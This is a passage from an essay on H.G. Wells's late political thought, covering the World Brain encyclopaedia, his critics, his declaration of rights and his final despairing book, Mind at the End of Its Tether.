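Wells did not want anyone to seize power to bring this about. In *World Brain* he complained that socialists had demanded the land and factories for generations without working out who could run them. He said that the world lacked a "Competent Receiver", borrowing the bankruptcy term for someone who takes charge of a failed firm. Revolutionaries who took over without one made matters worse, and a parliament of badly informed voters did little better. He proposed an informed public as the receiver, and the World Brain was supposed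 to create that public.

### The World Brain

The World Brain was Wells's proposal for a permanent world encyclopaedia and an organisation to keep it up to date. He described it in a lecture at the Royal Institution in November 1936. An ordinary person would see a row of volumes at home or in the local library, containing a general history of the world, the main facts in every field and the ideas on which society ran, all in plain language and with references to the original sources. Experts would choose and approve the encyclopaedia's extracts. Where they disagreed, the editors would print carefully chosen arguments from each side. In a 1937 essay, Wells added a complete index of human knowledge and copies on microfilm, so that a student anywhere in the world could project any book or document at home.

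Wells wanted a society of supporters to raise the money and begin the work. Permanent editorial boards would then take over, one for the whole and others for particular subjects. Universities and research institutes would send them new findings. The staff could work in many countries at once. Wells wanted them to guard the text jealously against propaganda and to treat myths as myths, however much people revered them.

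Wells thought an encyclopaedia could change how people behave, because people adapt by learning. But the people who knew most were scattered among separate universities and countries and had little influence, which left the public to "political and social adventurers of the coarsest sort". The encyclopaedia would bring their knowledge together, and teachers and journalists everywhere would draw on it. People in different countries would then start from the same facts and in time form a public opinion strong enough to direct governments.

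Schools had little time to teach children about the world. In 1937 Wells allowed six hours a week for it, forty weeks a year for ten years, which came to only 2,400 hours. He thought teachers were wasting many of those hours on kings and battles.

Wells had already tried to do the encyclopaedia's work himself in his outlines of history, biology and economics. He had hoped that specialists would be annoyed enough to write better ones, and his answer to condescending critics was "Damn you, do it better". Nobody did, and he complained that his survey of economic life, *The Work, Wealth and Happiness of Mankind*, had gone "largely unread".

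In *The Fate of Homo Sapiens* Wells, then seventy-two, was no longer sure that the plan could succeed in time. *Time* quoted him admitting that he did not know how to speed matters up, and denying that this was only "the distress of an old man in a hurry". He also worried that, even if somebody paid for the World Brain, it might fall into the hands of Nicholas Murray Butler, the much-decorated president of Columbia University. He was joking about pompous academics, but the governments that were taking over radio and cinema could capture an encyclopaedia too. If every school and newspaper relied on it, whoever controlled it could mislead far more people than someone who controlled one university. Staff in many countries would give some protection, but only while those countries left them alone.

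### Would better-informed people behave better?

Fagan thought Wells had the right goal but the wrong way of reaching it. He argued that Wells's schools would produce "merely unbelieving technicians" with no faith even in their own world community. Free and well-organised research is useful to a complicated society, but it does not give anyone a sense of duty.

This criticism is not quite fair to Wells's idea of education. Since 1896 he had counted morality among the things people learn, and he wanted schools to shape loyalties and habits as well as supply facts. But he also conceded much of Fagan's point. In *World Brain* he says that students of society must "assume certain desiderata" before they can do useful work, meaning that they must decide what they want before science can help them get it. For example, readers can learn from an encyclopaedia what poison gas does to the lungs, but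 they must already care about the people breathing it.

Germany was strong evidence for Fagan's side. Nearly half of its doctors joined the Nazi Party, and many of them had qualified before 1933, when German universities were free and among the best in the world. Wells could have said that these men had learned medicine in a nationalist country and never learned to think of humanity as one people. That is plausible, but it would mean that they needed lessons in loyalty to humanity, which more science would not have supplied.

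Marxists doubted that knowledge had so much power. Caudwell, an English Communist who had died fighting in Spain, classed Wells with the utopians in *H.G. Wells*, an essay published in 1938. He began with Friedrich Engels's jibe that for such people socialism "has only to be discovered to conquer all the world". A shipbuilder who profits from an arms race may understand where it is leading and still want the next contract. Wells needed a public that could overrule the shipbuilder, and it would have to win that power from people who did not want to give it up.

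### Would the great powers give up their armies?

Orwell made a similar point about states in "Wells, Hitler and the World State" (*Horizon*, August 1941). Sensible people had agreed with Wells for decades, he wrote, but they had no power, while Hitler had an army of millions. None of the five great military powers would think of submitting to a world state. Orwell concluded that Wells was "too sane to understand the modern world", because people act mostly out of feelings such as patriotism, religious belief and love of war, which liberal intellectuals write off as relics. He believed that the old-fashioned patriotism Wells despised had done more to keep Britain fighting after the fall of France than any hope of a better future.

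Wells did not expect governments to submit voluntarily. In *The Open Conspiracy* (1928) he had hoped that bankers, scientists and other capable people would bypass their governments and build world organisations until frontiers ceased to matter. Some world organisations already existed, such as the one through which countries had jointly run international mail since the 1870s. But governments could share control of the mail without giving up control of their air forces. Earle also thought it unsound to bypass the national state, and events have mostly supported him and Orwell. When the victors set up the United Nations in 1945, five great powers kept a veto over its use of force.

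Orwell also argued that science can serve tyranny. He wrote that much of what Wells had worked for, including planning, aeroplanes and state support for science, already existed in Nazi Germany, but all of it served "ideas appropriate to the Stone Age". Wells could have agreed. He had been saying since 1896 that civilised people have Stone Age natures, and in his 1939 introduction he complained that invention was doing harm in the hands of people unprepared for it. He had also shown science serving tyranny in *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), in which a surgeon carves animals into near-humans and teaches them to worship him. Griffith read the novel as a forecast of the totalitarian state. Wells wrote "Read my early works, you shit" to Orwell after Orwell repeated in a 1942 broadcast that Wells expected science to save the world.

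### Would a world state be a tyranny?

Griffith worried more that Wells's plan would succeed than that it would fail, because he feared that a planned world economy would turn into a "hardly less tyrannical bureaucracy". He quoted Bertrand Russell's picture of scientific rulers who live in aeroplanes for fear of assassination and regard their subjects as machines. Critics could also point to Wells's own *Anticipations* (1901), in which he put a self-chosen class of efficient people in charge of the world and said that the peoples who could not meet its needs would "have to go". A writer for Econlib, an American economics site, finds the future in that book closer to a dystopia than a utopia.

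By 1939 he had moved a long way from that. Wells (1940) titled the first chapter of *The Common Sense of War and Peace* "Grown Men Do Not Need Leaders". He argued that after subtracting the time any great man spent asleep, at meals and in the nursery, too few hours remain for him to have learned enough to think for a whole people. Wells wanted citizens to trust officials as they trust a plumber or a doctor, "conditionally, without either arrogance or subservience". He also said that a few lawless men had captured the state in both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and denied that these governments showed what happens when the state grows too strong.

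The argument about hours works against any dictator, but it does not show how a world state could keep one out. A householder can replace a bad plumber, but the subjects of a bad world government would have no other country to flee to. Wells also wrote, a few lines from his praise of free men, that would-be dictators ought to be shot once they became plainly dangerous, and that someone had "very properly murdered" the Louisiana politician Huey Long. He did not say who should decide when a politician had become that dangerous. He did see that a world government would need legal limits, and by then had begun drafting them in a declaration of human rights.

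## From the outbreak of war to Wells's last book

Britain declared war on Germany in September 1939, the month Wells turned seventy-three. Over the next five years he restated the argument of *The Fate of Homo Sapiens* in book after book, still hoping that people would act on it. He gave up hope in a short book published in 1945.

### The warning becomes a programme

Secker and Warburg printed *The New World Order* three times in January 1940. In it, Wells repeated the choice he had set out in 1939. People would either find a new way of living or go down through violence and misery to "the disastrous extinction of mankind". He added that these were not rhetorical phrases.

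Wells had changed his mind about Hitler's importance. In 1939 he had warned that Nazi Germany might bring disaster on the whole species. Now he called Hitler "a mere offensive pustule on the face of a deeply ailing world", and wrote that removing the Nazis would no more cure it than scraping heals measles. He thought the disease was the system of sovereign states and uncoordinated private business. The British had fought in 1914 to expel the Kaiser from what Wells called the world club, and they were now trying to expel Hitler in the same spirit, so he expected another eruption afterwards. He was partly right. The Allies destroyed the Nazi government in 1945, and by 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union both had atomic bombs and regarded each other as enemies.

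Wells wanted a worldwide debate, including the Germans, to take place during the war. He complained that publishers looked only for safe profits, and that people with plans for the world never answered one another because no audience made them. He also withdrew a charge he had made in *The Fate of Homo Sapiens*, where he had blamed the British Council, which promotes British culture abroad, for the journeys of a writer named Teeling. He had since learned that a Catholic newspaper had sent Teeling.

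The main addition was a declaration of the rights of man, which took up the tenth of the book's twelve chapters. It would give everyone, whatever their race, a right to food, housing, medical care and schooling, and let them travel freely about the world. It would forbid governments to torture people or to sterilise them without their consent. Wells had changed his mind about sterilisation, as in 1904 he had recommended sterilising "failures" as the way to improve the human stock. The declaration would give people in different countries something to agree on before they had a common government, and would limit that government once they had one.

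Wells and some friends then formed a committee to work on the text. *Angry Common Sense*, The Spectator's 1944 review of a later book, complained that the committee had included neither a historian nor a political philosopher, and that it had dodged most of the awkward questions about natural rights. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on Wells, updated in April 2025, connects his campaign with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in December 1948. Many other people drafted bills of rights in the 1940s, so his contribution is hard to measure.

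### Wells on his own career

In *The Common Sense of War and Peace*, a 1940 Penguin paperback, Wells wrote that his "leading preoccupation" since *The Time Machine* had been how to avert human extinction. He said he had never thought progress inevitable, "though numerous people chose to fancy that about me". He believed people might defeat "the impartial destructiveness of nature", but only by thinking hard and combining their scattered efforts.

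This is broadly true, but Wells remembered himself as more consistent than he had been. He dated *The Time Machine* to 1893, two years too early. He had come close to calling progress certain in 1902, when he told the Royal Institution that he believed in the greatness of human destiny. He also wrote in *The New World Order* that he "did not bother very much about war and peace" until 1914, because he and most of his generation thought war was dying out. Yet in *The War in the Air* (1908) he had described German airships wrecking New York. More accurately, he feared extinction from the 1890s onwards, and war became his main reason for this only after 1914.

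His memory of Russia had changed too. In 1940 he wrote that on his 1934 visit he had found nothing new there except the secret police and people spying on one another. But after interviewing Stalin on that visit, he had written that he had "never met a man more candid, fair and honest" (quoted in Gray).

Wells also found it hard to think about the whole species while his own country was at war. He opposed a negotiated peace, sensibly, because both sides would have to stay heavily armed and nobody would be any safer. But he went on to compare the advancing German soldiers to sheep and to a flight of locusts, and said that one had to kill them "because reason would be wasted on them", though a few months earlier he had wanted to reason with them. A world community would have to include some eighty million Germans, and he did not explain how people he thought beyond reason would become fit to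 join it.

### "Knowledge or extinction"

In 1942 Wells combined his warning, *The Fate of Homo Sapiens*, and his programme, *The New World Order*, in a single volume called *The Outlook for Homo Sapiens*. The new title was milder, since an outlook can improve, but the complaints were much the same. In *H. G. Wells and the Open Conspiracy*, Lachman quotes a passage from a 1946 edition about radio and film, which Wells thought governments were turning "against our mental freedoms".

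Wells treated the same subject as comedy in *All Aboard for Ararat* (1940). God asks a new Noah to build a second ark, and Noah agrees on condition that God travels as a passenger and leaves the steering to man. In *You Can't Be Too Careful* (1941), Wells wrote that people had not yet earned the name *Homo sapiens*. He called the species *Homo Tewler* instead, after the novel's timid and ignorant main character.

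The most substantial of the later books was *'42 to '44* (1944). The Spectator's reviewer quoted its thesis that the world was now one, that only world control of mechanical power could stop the species from destroying itself, and that there was no longer any practical excuse for dividing people into masters and men. Wells's remedy was learning. "Knowledge or extinction," he wrote. "There is no other choice for men." The reviewer thought few intelligent and honest people would dispute the thesis, but compared them to the mice in the fable who agreed that somebody should put a bell on the cat. Wells had explained what people needed to know but left open how knowing it would give them power over those who ran the world.

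Wells printed as an appendix the thesis for which the University of London had awarded him a doctorate of science at seventy-six. He argued in it that the single, continuous self is largely an illusion, useful to the animal that has it. This helps explain why he cared so much about the species. If a person is only a temporary arrangement, the human race is what lasts, and its extinction would be a far greater loss than any individual death. The reviewer thought the great Christian mystics had reached some of the same conclusions.

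Wells's book was unlikely to spread knowledge widely because it was so expensive. It cost two guineas, about a fortnight's pay for a private soldier, and the reviewer pointed out that young people in the forces had time to read but could not afford it. He found Wells "angry, not always scientific, and at times a little rattled", but still thought him more worth reading than anyone else then writing.

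### *Mind at the End of Its Tether*

Wells wrote his last book, *Mind at the End of Its Tether*, at seventy-eight, when he was seriously ill. It has only thirty-four pages. Heinemann published it late in 1945. According to Fourmilab (2003), Didier's American edition of 1946 combined it with *The Happy Turning*, an account of Wells's dreams of escape from wartime England, which is probably why some critics date *Mind at the End of Its Tether* to that year. Wells had written it before he heard of the atomic bomb, though most of its first readers must have had Hiroshima in mind.

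Wells began with a feeling that "a frightful queerness has come into life". Until recently, he wrote, a "certain logical consistency" had held events together, as gravity holds the planets. Now that consistency had gone, and everything was "driving anyhow to anywhere at a steadily increasing velocity". He no longer shared the common assumption that reason would return after a period of confusion. Alluding to his novel *The Shape of Things to Come*, he wrote that there was no "pattern of things to come". He concluded that the end of "everything we call life" was near and that there was "no way out, round, or through".

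Later in the book Wells went back to the fossil record and reached a less absolute conclusion. In a passage from *Mind at the End of Its Tether* that the publisher quotes for *The Last Books of H.G. Wells* (2006), he wrote that man "must go steeply up or down" and that down was more likely. If man went up, he would have to change so much that "he must cease to be a man". Some better-adapted animal would take over, perhaps from an unrelated line or perhaps descended from a few unusually adaptable human beings. Wells had said in 1894 that the fossils never show a dominant species succeeded by its own descendants, but in 1945 he left that possibility open, though he would not have called the descendants human.

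These two conclusions conflict, because if everything we call life is about to end, no animal will be left to replace us. Wells had meant the essay partly as an update to his history of the world, and he may have added the new despair to older material without reconciling the two.

A worse problem is that the claim about broken order undermines Wells's own predictions. In 1902 he had said that people could forecast the future by reasoning from general causes. If events no longer follow from causes, nobody can make such forecasts, including forecasts of extinction, yet Wells went on predicting after he gave up this method. He also had little evidence that anything so fundamental had changed. The war had killed tens of millions of people by 1945, but historians can trace it step by step through decisions, grievances and shortages, as they can earlier wars.

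In 1939 Wells blamed the lag of people's ideas behind their inventions, and thought they could still correct it. In 1945 he described a danger with no identifiable cause and therefore no remedy. He also changed how he used his favourite biblical phrase, "the stars in their courses", writing in 1939 that they were fighting against national frontiers and in 1945 that they had turned against man himself.

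### Had Wells always been a pessimist?

A note in the University of Illinois Library's *Mind at the End of its Tether* (2016) reads *The Time Machine* as a warning of what people might become if they did not change their behaviour, and contrasts it with Wells's last book, in which the end is inevitable. This overstates how hopeful the early Wells was. Near the end of *The Time Machine*, the traveller goes thirty million years ahead and finds a dead world under a dying sun, which no change of behaviour could have prevented.

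Gray uses endings like this to argue that Wells was pessimistic from the start. He calls the early nightmares and the later utopias "two sides of the same divided mind". Moura Budberg, the Russian woman Wells loved in his last decades, admitted that the Soviet secret police had planted her on him, and he begged her to stay anyway. Gray thinks Wells learned from this that he was no more rational than the masses, and that the rational elite he had relied on did not exist.

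But Wells learned the truth about Budberg in the 1930s and went on campaigning for another ten years. In his mid-seventies he drafted a declaration of rights, which he would hardly have done if he had never believed in a human future. Even Gray implies that Wells once had hopes, since he writes that they had come to nothing.

The American critic Lionel Trilling took the opposite view in the lecture excerpted in Contemporary Thinkers' *Mind in the Modern World*. He described Wells as "old and ill and sunk in despair over the Second World War", repudiating a belief he had once held passionately. Many earlier readers had also taken Wells for an optimist. In *Homo Sapiens and H. G. Wells* (1939), Smith placed him among those who believed in human goodness and perfectibility and denied original sin. Smith had missed the savage "natural man" of the 1896 essay, a biological idea close to original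 sin.

Illness and the war cannot fully explain Wells's despair, which began before either had done its worst. Lachman quotes Wells admitting by 1938 that "a certain defeatism" had invaded his mind, and that the bombing of open cities had nearly broken his spirit. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* finds the same disillusion in his fiction, especially *The Holy Terror* (1939), whose hero unites the world and turns into a paranoid tyrant. It also notes that Wells made "The Country of the Blind" much bleaker when he revised it that year. In the 1904 version, a sighted man escapes from a valley of blind people who want to remove his eyes. In the revision, he sees that the mountainside is about to fall on them, but nobody believes him. Wells also used a landslide in *The Fate of Homo Sapiens*, but there the people still had a chance to stop it.

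In August 1945 a columnist in The Spectator reported a letter from Wells, who was ill. Journalists had been praising him for predicting the atomic bomb in his novels, but in the letter he brought up his 1894 essay "The Extinction of Man". This supports Gray, although a sick man in a dark mood might well pick the darkest of his early writings.

Peter Bowler's account in *A History of the Future* fits the evidence better than either extreme. He describes Wells as convinced that science could improve the world, but worried that human nature and a badly run society would lead people to misuse it. The book's reviewer in the New Statesman (2017) likewise called Wells "himself divided in his vision of the future".

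In his essay for The Public Domain Review, Bowler connects this division with evolution. Wells saw history as a branching tree, whereas most earlier believers in progress had seen a ladder. Mammals were insignificant in the age of the dinosaurs, and Europe was for a long time far from the forefront of human progress, so nobody could have predicted the rise of either. Inventions were no easier to foresee. Wells expected monorail trains balanced by gyroscopes to cross the sea on a single cable, but they never came into use. He also thought aircraft would not be commonplace until 1950. In 1932 he called for universities to appoint "Professors of Foresight". Anyone who thinks the future is this unpredictable has reason for both hope and fear.

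Bowler's account fits Wells's books up to 1944, but not his last, in which he called the end unavoidable. Wells had feared extinction since his twenties, and his confidence that people would prevent it had been failing since at least 1938. His certainty that it would happen was new, and the war and his illness are the most likely reasons for it.

### His later reputation

The English critic Colin Wilson, whom Lachman quotes, called *Mind at the End of Its Tether* "the most pessimistic single utterance in modern literature". One of Wells's contemporaries attributed the pessimism to peevishness at a world that had refused to accept him as its Messiah. Few people read the book. Fourmilab attributes the small print runs and the scarcity of later editions to its pessimism. The rest of Wells's late political writing is also little read, and *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* describes the public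 Wells, as opposed to the novelist, as "now essentially unread".

Historians of the idea of human extinction have given Wells little or no place. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, sets out a long timeline that includes Mary Shelley and Olaf Stapledon but not Wells. He writes that fears of degeneration eclipsed fears of extinction after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. That fits the Eloi, but Wells also wrote about extinction. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* credits Wells's *The World Set Free* as arguably the first discussion of atomic weapons as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. The choice is odd because humanity survives the war in that novel. "The Extinction of Man", in which Wells asked directly whether the species would last, has a better claim to a place in the history.
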